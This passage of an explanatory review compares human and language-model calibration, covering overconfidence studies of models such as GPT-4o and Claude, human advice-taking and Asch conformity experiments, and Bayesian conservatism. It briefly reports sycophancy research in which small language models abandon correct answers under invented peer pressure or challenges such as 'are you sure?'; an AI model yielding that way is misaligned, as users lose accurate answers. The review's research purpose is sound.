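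Sun and colleagues gave people more reason to be careful than they gave the models. Participants first had to pass a comprehension test, and they had the best chance of winning a $5 prize if they reported their confidence truthfully. The models were only asked for a percentage, after a prompt that had them explain their reasoning and list the facts they had used. The main human sample excludes 43 of the 588 people who finished, because they gave less than 50% confidence on at least half of their questions. Including them would lower people's average confidence by about 1.5 points, so excluding them does not explain why people were less overconfident than the models.

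Much of people's advantage came from admitting that they were guessing. They gave a confidence of 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, and those answers were right 54% of the time. On the remaining answers, they were overconfident by roughly 8 points. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were when they gave the same confidence.

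Random error produces too much confidence at the top of the scale and slightly too little at the bottom. A 10-point fall in confidence went with a fall in accuracy of about 5 points in people and about 26 points in GPT-4o. Random error can only make accuracy fall by less than confidence, so it cannot explain GPT-4o's overconfidence.

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about a subject to be least aware of their ignorance. A person asked about a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little Roman history, but they argue that a model cannot detect what its training data left out.

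A simpler reading is that GPT-4o used only the top of the scale to express its whole range of uncertainty. According to the fitted line for the full set of questions, it was right about 80% of the time when it said 100%, and 54% of the time when it said 90%. People's accuracy fell by the same amount as their stated confidence went from 100% to 50%. When GPT-4o said 90%, it therefore meant about as much as when a person said she was guessing. A user who knew this could correct for it, but most users presumably take the number at face value.

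### What people do with a model's confidence

Sun and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. After answering ten questions, participants could revise each answer and their confidence in it. Before revising, one group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, a second group saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new. The main analysis covers 1,161 people.

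The control group hardly changed. Among people who saw only a model's answer, the share of right answers rose from 63.0% to 69.0%, while confidence rose from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's confidence, the share of right answers rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, and confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%, so their overconfidence grew from 6 points to about 15. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the model's confidence as well made people surer but not significantly more accurate. Nearly all of the change came from people who were unsure at first, and those with above-average confidence barely changed.

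By Bayes' rule, the people who had been unsure were right to give weight to the models' answers, but they overestimated the models' reliability. The three models were right only 62 to 81% of the time, so someone who treats a model's stated confidence of 95% as its accuracy will end up far too sure, even if she applies the rule perfectly.

### Predicting one's own score

Cash and colleagues measured overconfidence mainly by asking people and models to estimate their total score, rather than by averaging their confidence in each answer. They ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, using models that were free to the public at the time. On the football games, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated its score at 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie's early poster on the work, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, therefore described ChatGPT as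 well calibrated, people as slightly underconfident and Bard as marginally overconfident.

These labels depend heavily on sample size. A gap of 2 points was enough to label people "underconfident" because 502 took part, whereas Bard's gap of 9 points fell just short of statistical significance because it came from only ten weekly runs. On predictions for nine Academy Awards, people estimated they would get 4.29 right and got 3.65, while ChatGPT estimated 5.83 and got 5.20. Both overestimated by about 0.6 awards, but the poster called ChatGPT well calibrated and people overconfident. The later paper acknowledges that 15 runs of ChatGPT were too few to detect an error of that size. Gemini, Bard's successor, estimated 6.13 and got 6.13.

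Averages can also hide large individual errors that cancel out. The typical person's football estimate was 15.7 points away from their own result, and ChatGPT's was 9.4. With only 12 to 16 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be about 10 points off by chance, so ChatGPT did about as well as anyone could.

### Revising the estimate afterwards

In the last three studies, Cash and colleagues asked for an estimate of the total score twice, once after a short practice round with feedback and again after the main round, for which nobody received results. The first task was to recognise 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. The second was to answer 22 general trivia questions that were hard to look up. The third was to answer 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, such as whether engineering courses got better ratings than fine arts courses. Each question in the second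 and third tasks had two possible answers. Each model completed the sketch task 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times each.

| Task | Who | Expected | Right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | 164 people | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| General trivia (22) | 110 people | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
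| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| University trivia (30) | 110 people | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

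In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article, Cash describes people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and afterwards estimate 16. People's results on the university trivia nearly matched those numbers. Cash says the models, if anything, became more overconfident. The most striking example is Gemini, which recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average but afterwards raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14.

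Cash and colleagues attribute the difference to what people notice during a task. People remember struggling with a question and can use that memory to estimate their score. Models presumably don't have this feeling of difficulty. A model could also make its final estimate by adding up the confidence it stated for each answer, which would carry any overconfidence in the answers over to the total.

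The average scores alone are weak evidence that people learned from the experience. People lowered their estimate in all three tasks. In the general trivia, where their first estimate had been about right, they lowered it to 9.69, below the 11 they would have got by tossing a coin. People may simply finish a difficult quiz feeling that they did badly, which improves their estimate if it was too high and worsens it otherwise. The averages are also weak evidence that the Claude models learned. Haiku lowered its estimate both times and came closer to its score. Sonnet raised its estimate both times, which made it more accurate in the general trivia, where it had been underconfident, but less accurate in the university trivia.

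Individual errors in the drawing game are better evidence of learning. The typical person's estimate was off by 2.95 sketches before the game and by 2.36 after it, a drop of 0.59. The average estimate fell by 0.23, and if everyone had just lowered their estimates, the error could not have fallen by more than that. People must therefore have moved their estimates towards their own scores, and some must have raised them. ChatGPT's typical error grew from 1.47 to 3.67 sketches.

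In 24 comparisons of typical error, before or after a task, the models had smaller errors than people in 13 and larger errors in seven. Both versions of Sonnet had smaller errors than people in every comparison. But Cash and colleagues caution that 100 runs of one model are more like one person taking a quiz 100 times than like 100 people. The comparisons also cover only particular versions of four products, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

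### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone who is overconfident on average may still know which of her answers are doubtful. Cash and colleagues tested this by measuring how well people's and models' stated confidence in each answer separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they pooled everyone's answers to the general trivia, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76.

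Pooling probably puts people at a disadvantage. If one person says 60% when she is fairly sure and another says 90%, the pooled ranking mixes up their answers, even if each can tell which of her own answers are more likely to be wrong. Repeated runs of one model should use the scale more consistently. When Cash and colleagues scored each person separately and averaged the results, people's score on the general trivia rose to 0.55, still below Sonnet's 0.66. On the sketches, people scored 0.83, significantly better than ChatGPT's 0.77. They also did slightly better than Sonnet and Haiku on the university trivia, though all scores there were close to chance.

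Experts and models seem more alike in a field that the experts know well. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* had both judge pairs of research abstracts. It inferred each model's confidence from how much more predictable one abstract was to the model than the other, rather than asking for it. Both experts and models were right more often when they were more confident. The paper calls both "calibrated" in this sense, which does not mean that their confidence matched their accuracy.

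### Whether the same questions mislead both

People and models can be equally overconfident on average but overconfident on different questions. Cash and colleagues therefore calculated overconfidence for each item and correlated people's results with the models'. For the sketches, the correlation between people and ChatGPT was 0.91. For the university trivia, the correlations with the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. For the general trivia, they were close to zero.

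This measure depends heavily on accuracy, since anyone who is fairly sure of a wrong answer is overconfident on that item. The correlations in accuracy followed the same order, at 0.87 for ChatGPT on the sketches, 0.50 to 0.71 on the university trivia and 0.05 to 0.21 on the general trivia. A plausible explanation is that a poor sketch of an owl misleads both people and models, and that both have similar expectations about universities because models learn from what people write. The general trivia asked for facts such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024, and people and models may have drawn on different relevant information.

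Sun and colleagues found a similar mismatch on their yes/no questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between people's average confidence on each question and the models'. They point out that this makes a model more useful as an adviser, because people who are unsure of an answer can expect the model to do about as well on that question as on any other.

The earlier use of Bayes' rule assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the answerer's. On the general trivia questions, this was nearly true between people and models, but overconfidence correlated at 0.41 to 0.83 in all pairs of models but one. On questions of that kind, a person's disagreement is therefore better evidence that a model is wrong than disagreement from another, equally accurate model.

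### Results for newer models

The models in these direct comparisons date from March 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were deliberately hard. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash says that the team avoided straightforward questions because models would get them all right with high confidence. Gigerenzer and Juslin criticised a similar choice of questions in research on people.

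ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models stated their confidence in each answer.

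The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing every answer and always saying 25%.

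The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so this does not prove that all five were badly calibrated. A model that said 60% every time and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, worse than the guesser. A calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, though, so the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does show serious miscalibration. Most of that miscalibration came from overconfidence on the spatial puzzles and the wording of books.

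Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On facts that hardly anyone could know, the best models tended to give 25% as their confidence, which is the chance of a blind guess being right, but they were right more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence, but it could also mean that some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended.

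Some newer language models are not overconfident at all on these questions, so the gap that Sun and colleagues found is not a fixed property of language models. Whether people still have an advantage over the other models is less clear, because the human baseline in *ConfidenceBench* is a single volunteer. That volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. The test also did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

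## How often people revise when another person disagrees

Psychologists find that people tend to move too little when another person disagrees, as we would expect if they are overconfident. When people see someone else's numerical estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, although going halfway would usually make them more accurate. Responses vary widely, and people often ignore the other estimate altogether. The average also comes mostly from private, anonymous exchanges, whereas people facing a unanimous group can end up contradicting what they plainly see.

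### How an advice experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from judge-adviser experiments, in which one person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then change her own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 undergraduates date 15 events from the past 300 years. He didn't tell them until they had finished that they would go through the questions again. The second time, each student saw her own estimate next to another student's, which the computer had picked at random from a pool of 50, and then gave a final estimate. Yaniv never revealed the right answers, but he paid a shekel for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, so students had a reason to use the advice well.

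In Yaniv's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early. The midpoint of their estimates is a year and a half off. A student who moved 27% of the way toward the adviser's estimate, the average in this experiment, would end at about 1885, which is 16 years off.

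Averaging works so well here because the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors nearly cancel. If the adviser had said 1941, both estimates would have been too late, by 36 and 72 years, and the midpoint would have been 54 years off. Picking one of the two at random would give the same error on average. Averaging therefore never does worse than a random pick does on average, and it sometimes does much better. Choosing one estimate is better only for a judge who can often tell which is closer.

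In the terms used earlier, the students' average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5. As a group they had no good reason to favour themselves, because their first estimates were off by 56 years on average and the advisers' by 50. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

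best weight on advice = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

Here *s* is the typical size of the judge's error and *a* is the typical size of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.27 would be right if the adviser's typical error were about 1.6 times as large as the judge's, so the students acted as if they were considerably more accurate than their advisers. Yaniv, too, takes the low weights as a sign that people overrate their own knowledge.

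Yaniv cites earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people moved 20 to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, and in another, forecasters gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of statistical ones.

### Good and bad advisers

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency egocentric discounting. They also found that people quickly judge how good an adviser is, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Their participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but Yaniv reports that they discounted both. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, summarise research of this kind as showing that people move almost 50% of the way towards perfect advice, about 30% towards average advice and about 10% towards bad advice.

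A meta-analysis of 129 samples, with 17,296 people, found that the average weight people gave to advice was 0.39. It was 0.48 when the experimenters suggested that the advice was good, for instance by calling the adviser an expert. It was 0.37 when they described the adviser neutrally and 0.32 when they suggested that the advice was poor, but the difference between these two averages was not statistically significant.

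The weight of 0.48 is close to an even split, which is too low for an expert's advice. If an expert's errors are typically half as large as the judge's, the formula gives the advice a weight of 0.8. People may therefore lose more accuracy by underusing advice from experts than by underusing advice from their equals.

With a neutral adviser, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as forecasts and ratings. Age, gender and how individualistic the participants' culture was did not predict how far they moved.

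The overall figure of 0.39 may be too high. The pattern of results suggests that some studies finding low weights were never published, and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero. In 111 of the 129 samples, judge and adviser communicated only by computer, so the figure is also weak evidence about face-to-face disagreement.

### What the average hides

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, observed that people tend to either choose one of the two estimates or average them. If 40% of people ignore the advice and 60% go halfway, the mean weight on the advice is 0.3, although nobody moves 30% of the way. The mean is also 0.3 if 30% adopt the adviser's estimate and the rest ignore it.

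These groups would differ greatly in how much they gained if judge and adviser were equally accurate, their errors were independent, and people who chose one estimate couldn't tell which was better. The table shows how much of the benefit of averaging each group would get under these assumptions, measured by the fall in average squared error.

| How a group reaches a mean weight of 0.3 | Share of the possible gain |
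|---|---|
| Everyone moves 30% of the way | 84% |
| 60% go halfway, 40% ignore the advice | 60% |
| 30% adopt the advice, 70% ignore it | 0% |

The last group gains nothing because the estimates its members adopt are, on average, no better than the ones they give up. It is also the only group in which people replace their own answer entirely with someone else's, which is the closest thing to a flip in experiments with numerical estimates. A mean weight of 0.3 therefore cannot be compared with a language model's flip rate of 30%, or with any other flip rate, unless the researcher also reports the distribution of the weights.

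In Yaniv's first study, the weight on the other person's estimate was between 0 and 0.3 for 58% of the 450 final estimates, around 0.5 for 20%, and 0.7 or more for 22%. The lowest group includes both estimates that stayed the same and estimates that moved up to about a third of the way, so at most 58% stayed exactly the same. The highest group moved most or all of the way to a stranger's figure, which suggests that people are not uniformly stubborn.

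Himmelstein (2022) re-analysed several advice experiments and found three peaks in each distribution of the weights people gave the advice. In his model, a person first decides quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then works out how far to move only if she compromises. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Compromise here includes any partial move towards the advice, however small. The rates vary too much between studies to give a single figure for how often people stick to their estimate.

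### Knowledge and distance

People who know more move less toward advice. In Yaniv's first study, the half of the students whose first estimates were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. In a second study, with 48 participants, Yaniv also varied how far the advice was from the student's own estimate. The computer picked real estimates that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years away.

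| | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The less accurate students gave the advice about as much weight as their own estimates, so egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion, is not universal. The more accurate students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimates. Both patterns could be sensible. If a student's estimate is nearly right, advice that differs from it by 94 years must be badly wrong. A student who is far from the truth, however, can learn a lot from very different advice. Nobody had told the students which group they were in, so they must have had some sense of how much they knew.

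People can also tell, to some extent, whether advice is good. In a third study, with 76 participants, Yaniv created the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's estimate or subtracting the same number from it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. At the intermediate distance, the more accurate students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice pointing towards the truth and 0.23 to advice pointing away from it. For the less accurate students, the weights were 0.40 and 0.28.

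### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. A student who dated the canal to 1905 may remember a film or a history lesson behind that date, but gets only the date 1830 from the adviser. This would also explain why more knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can think of more evidence for their own view. Yaniv argues that a general wish to see oneself as superior would not explain why people adjust the weight they give advice according to how much they know and how good the advice is.

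A rival explanation is that people believe their own judgement is better. Naïve realism is the assumption that one sees things as they are, which implies that anyone who disagrees must be biased or mistaken. Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2012), in *Naïve Realism and Capturing the "Wisdom of Dyads"*, found that members of a pair considered their own estimates more "objective" than their partner's, and that the larger this difference was, the less weight they gave their partner's. This correlation doesn't rule out Yaniv's account, because someone who remembers good reasons for her estimate would also call it objective.

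Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental Aggregation Strategies Depend on Whether the Self Is Involved*, compared the two explanations and concluded that neither was adequate. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when asked to combine other people's estimates. They received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgements in both cases. People therefore know how to average, but something about having their own estimate stops them.

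The distance between two estimates also has a different effect when both are one's own. In *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014), people estimated the same quantity twice and then settled on a final answer. They were more likely to combine their two estimates when these were further apart. Yaniv's more accurate students were less likely to combine an adviser's estimate with their own as the distance grew. People may treat a large gap between their own guesses as a reason to hedge, but take a large gap from a stranger's guess as a sign that the stranger is wrong.

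People may use advice better when they have not already formed an opinion. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) gave participants other people's estimates of the calories in various foods. Some participants could form their own opinion first, but others could not because they did not see which food the estimates were about. Those who did not know which food it was made more accurate final estimates but were less confident in them.

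Some researchers doubt that discounting advice is an error outside the laboratory. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that trusting people too much in everyday life can do serious harm. Unlike the honest advisers in these experiments, real ones may want to sell something. A habit of discounting advice could therefore be reasonable in general and still cost people money in Yaniv's experiment.

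Participants may also take more advice in experiments than they would elsewhere. Rebholz and Hütter (2022), in *The Advice Less Taken*, note that participants usually know from the start that advice may come, so they may treat the first estimate as provisional, put less effort into it and give it up more readily. Yaniv's students in the first study made their estimates without knowing there would be a second round, and they gave advice a weight of 0.27, well below the overall average of 0.39. Many other differences between the studies could explain this gap, but advance warning matters for any comparison with language models, which researchers usually challenge without warning.

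### Pairs who talk

In most advice experiments, the adviser cannot argue back. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, studied pairs who had to reach agreement. In their first study, 66 Israeli business students worked in pairs to estimate nine statistics, such as how much an average family of four spends on food each month. Each student first answered alone, then saw their partner's estimate and revised their own. The pair then agreed on a joint estimate, and each student answered individually again. Half of the pairs reached their joint estimate by discussion, while the others silently exchanged numbers until they agreed.

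In the first revision, before any discussion, students moved an average of 30.4% of the way to their partner's estimate, and in 72.7% of cases they stayed closer to their own estimate than to their partner's. They were more likely to stay closer to their own when the two estimates were further apart. Minson and colleagues think people should instead move more when they disagree more, because estimates that are far apart are more likely to lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is when moving helps most.

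Reaching agreement improved accuracy beyond the first revision, and pairs who discussed their estimates improved more than pairs who only exchanged numbers. The difference came from pairs whose first estimates had both been too high or both too low. Averaging cannot help such a pair much, but talking let them work out whose estimate was better. When the students answered individually again, those who had talked were still more accurate than after the first revision, while those who had only exchanged numbers were not significantly more accurate. This suggests that people revise more usefully when they can hear the reasons for a disagreement.

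In a second study, with 76 students, Minson and colleagues told half of the pairs the correct answer after each question, but this made little difference to how much they revised. These students moved 27.5% of the way towards their partner on the next questions and the others moved 26.6%, a difference well within chance. In another study, students moved further towards their partner's estimate and became more accurate when they asked about their partner's reasons than when they explained their own.

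Discussion can also reduce accuracy if it starts before people write down their own answers. In an experiment by Minson and Mueller, pairs who estimated together from the start were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, whereas the average of two independent individuals' estimates was off by 34.4. Committing to an answer first may make people less likely to change it, as Deutsch and Gerard found with line judgements, but it gives the pair two independent estimates to start from.

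Pairs who share a bias gain little accuracy from discussing their estimates. Minson and colleagues asked long-term ballroom dance partners to estimate their competition scores. Both partners tended to overrate their performance, and collaborating did not make them more accurate. Their errors were not independent, which is the problem described earlier.

### When everyone else disagrees

Adding more advisers has little effect on how much people revise numerical estimates. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that participants gave advice about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight opinions. In a working paper, Yaniv found that people mostly counted the opinions close to their own and ignored distant ones. Participants in the most famous experiments on group influence could not do this, because everyone else in the group gave the same answer.

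In Asch's study, described earlier, seven to nine students sat together and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of them were working for Asch. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line before the real participant spoke. The 123 real participants gave the group's answer, or another wrong one, in about 37% of those rounds, while people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time.

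This average is also misleading, because about a quarter of the participants never yielded and some yielded nearly every time. Writers can cite the study as evidence that people are mostly independent, because most answers were right, or that they are easily swayed, because most participants gave at least one wrong answer.

In variations that Asch described in a 1955 article, *Opinions and Social Pressure*, participants facing a single opponent answered correctly nearly every time. They went along with two opponents in about 14% of rounds and with three in about 32%, but larger majorities added little. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Participants also made far fewer errors when the dissenter was even more wrong than the majority, so the ally helped mainly by breaking the group's unanimity. The small language models that Qu and colleagues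 tested likewise gave up far fewer right answers when their invented peers were divided.

A single opponent had less effect in Asch's experiments than a single adviser has in the advice experiments, where one adviser is enough to move people about a third of the way. This is probably because Asch's participants could see the lines, while Yaniv's students were guessing at dates. Someone with clear evidence has good reason to discount one person who disagrees, and Kelly's view of peer disagreement allows this. It takes several people who agree with each other to make her doubt what she sees or hesitate to say it.

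*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies that used Asch's line task in 17 countries. It found that conformity had declined in American studies since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist cultures. The meta-analysis of advice-taking found no such cultural difference. This may be because Asch's participants risked embarrassment by answering in front of the group, whereas people in advice experiments usually answer anonymously.

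In *The Power of Social Influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated Asch's experiment with 210 participants, each placed with five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%. Deutsch and Gerard's prize had increased errors, but it rewarded groups rather than individuals. On political statements, Franzen and Mader's participants conformed to the group in 38% of cases.

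### Whether revising made people more accurate

Revising reduced the average error in Yaniv's first two studies, from 56 years to 45 in the first and from 50 to 40 in the second. It helped because the advice came from other students who knew something. In the third study, a computer generated the advice without regard to what anyone believed, and the error barely changed.

In the second study, the less accurate students cut their error by 27% and the more accurate ones by 6%. The advice improved more on what the less accurate students already knew, and they gave it more weight.

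Discounting the other person's estimate made the students only slightly less accurate in two of these studies. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight in his first study by 0.17, which would have brought the average up to the best value in hindsight, would have reduced the students' error by only a few per cent more. The difference was not statistically significant. In Minson and colleagues' first study, the students' typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.4 at first and 2.1 after revision. Simply averaging the two first estimates would also have given an error of a factor of about 2.1.

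This is because moving even part of the way captures most of the benefit (84% in the table), and because people give more weight to advice that points towards the truth. But Soll and Larrick found averaging more effective than choosing, so people who switch between ignoring and adopting advice probably lose more of the benefit than those who always move a little.

Taking advice can also make people more overconfident. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) identifies conditions under which this happens, and Sun and colleagues' participants became more overconfident when they saw a language model's answer. Someone can therefore revise in the right direction and still end up with less accurate confidence than she started with.

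### Changed exam answers

Exam papers provide evidence about how people revise their answers when nobody advises them. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, examined the erasure marks on 1,561 psychology students' multiple-choice exams and counted 3,291 changed answers. Of these changes, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Many students nonetheless believe that they should stick with their first instinct. Kruger and colleagues attribute this belief to regret. Students who change a right answer to a wrong one feel that they threw away a mark they had, so they remember it better than a mark they lost by not changing an answer.

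The students chose which answers to change, so these figures do not show that they should have changed more. If they had also had to reconsider the answers they were sure of, most of which were probably right, the share of harmful changes could have been much higher than 25%.

The classroom figures are still a useful standard for models. If a model could choose which answers to reconsider, and chose as well as these students did, it would make about two beneficial changes for each harmful one.

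### Challenges that name no rival answer

Each of these designs can overstate or understate how often people would give up an answer when someone only asks "are you sure?" An adviser who says 1830 tells the student which way to move and how far, and Asch's majority also supplied an answer. Exam candidates choose which answers to reconsider. A person who is asked "are you sure?" gets no alternative answer and doesn't choose which answer is questioned.

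Herzog and Hertwig came closer to a bare challenge in an earlier experiment on historical dates. As Boing Boing (2009) describes it, they told some participants to assume that their first estimate was "off the mark", think of reasons why, and guess again. Others made a second guess without these instructions. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more for those told to assume an error. The instructions gave no rival date, but unlike "are you sure?", they told people to look for reasons they might be wrong. Everyone also had to make a second estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would choose to abandon their first.

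Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then labelled each claim likely true or likely false, and participants could change their rating. The labels were right half the time. Even when a label came with no explanation, more than half of the participants moved their rating towards it.

This is not a flip rate either, because it includes people who kept their verdict. A participant who moved from −8 to −5 counts as influenced, even though she still thinks the claim is false. So does one who already agreed and became more certain. With only two possible verdicts, telling someone that a claim she judged true is likely to be false also gives her the other answer. People may also respond differently to a supposed fact-checking system than to a person who disagrees.

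Forensic psychologists have used a challenge closer to the one in the sycophancy experiments. In the test that Gudjonsson introduced in *A New Scale of Interrogative Suggestibility* (1984), a person hears a short story and answers 20 questions about it. Whatever her score, the examiner then tells her firmly that she has made a number of errors and must answer all the questions again more accurately, and counts how many answers she changes. As with the FlipFlop challenge, the examiner gives no rival answer and no reason, and doesn't tell her which of her answers were wrong.

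The test was designed to identify people who give in to pressure in police interviews. Of its 20 questions, 15 are misleading, for instance because they ask about details that were not in the story. A change may therefore make an answer more accurate or less accurate, and the number of changes alone does not show which. The examiner also rebukes the person for the answers as a whole, so the person can choose which ones to reconsider.

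## How people respond to evidence against what they believe

Most advice experiments don't tell participants how reliable the adviser is, so it is easier to measure how much people revised their answers than how much they should have. Psychologists avoid this problem by using evidence whose strength can be calculated. In these experiments, people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, although they overreact slightly to very weak evidence. However, participants rarely care which answer turns out to be right. People may be more reluctant to change their beliefs about politics or themselves. Some famous experiments suggested that contrary evidence even strengthens such beliefs, but later research has mostly failed to find that effect.

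### Drawing chips from an urn

*Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter by Edwards (2013, first published in 1968), describes how people judge where a sample came from. In his example, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, eight red and four blue. The task is to judge how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

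Before the draw, the odds that the chips come from the mostly red urn are even. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to be drawn from that urn as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. A single red chip should raise a person's confidence that the urn is the mostly red one from 50% to 70%. With eight red and four blue chips, the blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and a probability of 97%.

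Most people say 70 or 80%. An answer of 75% would be right if there were only 1.3 surplus chips instead of four, so someone who gives it is using about a third of the evidence. Edwards called this conservatism. He found that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but by too little.

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found conservatism in three experiments. It did not depend on how likely each possibility was at the start, but it was weaker when each piece of evidence was less useful for telling which possibility was true.

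A meta-analysis of 16 papers with tasks like this one found that people used, on average, about 20% of the evidence, or 38% in experiments that paid for accuracy. After a single draw, however, they used 70%, or 86% when paid, which is fairly close to Bayes' rule. They fall far short of the rule after a dozen draws.

### The strength and weight of evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) explain why people have more trouble with larger samples. People attend mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and adjust too little for its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is.

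In one experiment, people heard about a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, and had to judge whether that side was heads. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 are equally good evidence, because heads lead by three in both cases, and either result should make a person 77% sure. Participants were typically about 85% sure after three out of three, but only about 60% sure after ten out of 17. The same people over-reacted to a small, striking sample and under-reacted to a larger, less striking one.

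Three friends all objecting is more striking than a survey in which 55% of a thousand experts object, but the survey may be far more informative. If people treat opinions as they treat coin spins, they will give the friends' objections too much weight and the survey too little.

### Weak signals

People can also over-react to a single piece of evidence if it is weak enough. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments had hardly tested evidence this weak. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin, which concluded that under-reaction was "by far the dominant direction of bias", lists 21 papers on such tasks in its appendix. Participants in those studies never saw a signal that pointed to the right answer less than 60% of the time.

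Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people online a version of the urn problem with two decks of cards. They varied how different the decks were, so that one card should have raised a participant's confidence from 50% to anything between 50.5% and 95.3%. They then fitted a formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the log-odds that the card should produce. The table shows the confidence that the formula implies.

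| Confidence prescribed by Bayes' rule | Confidence implied by the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 88% |

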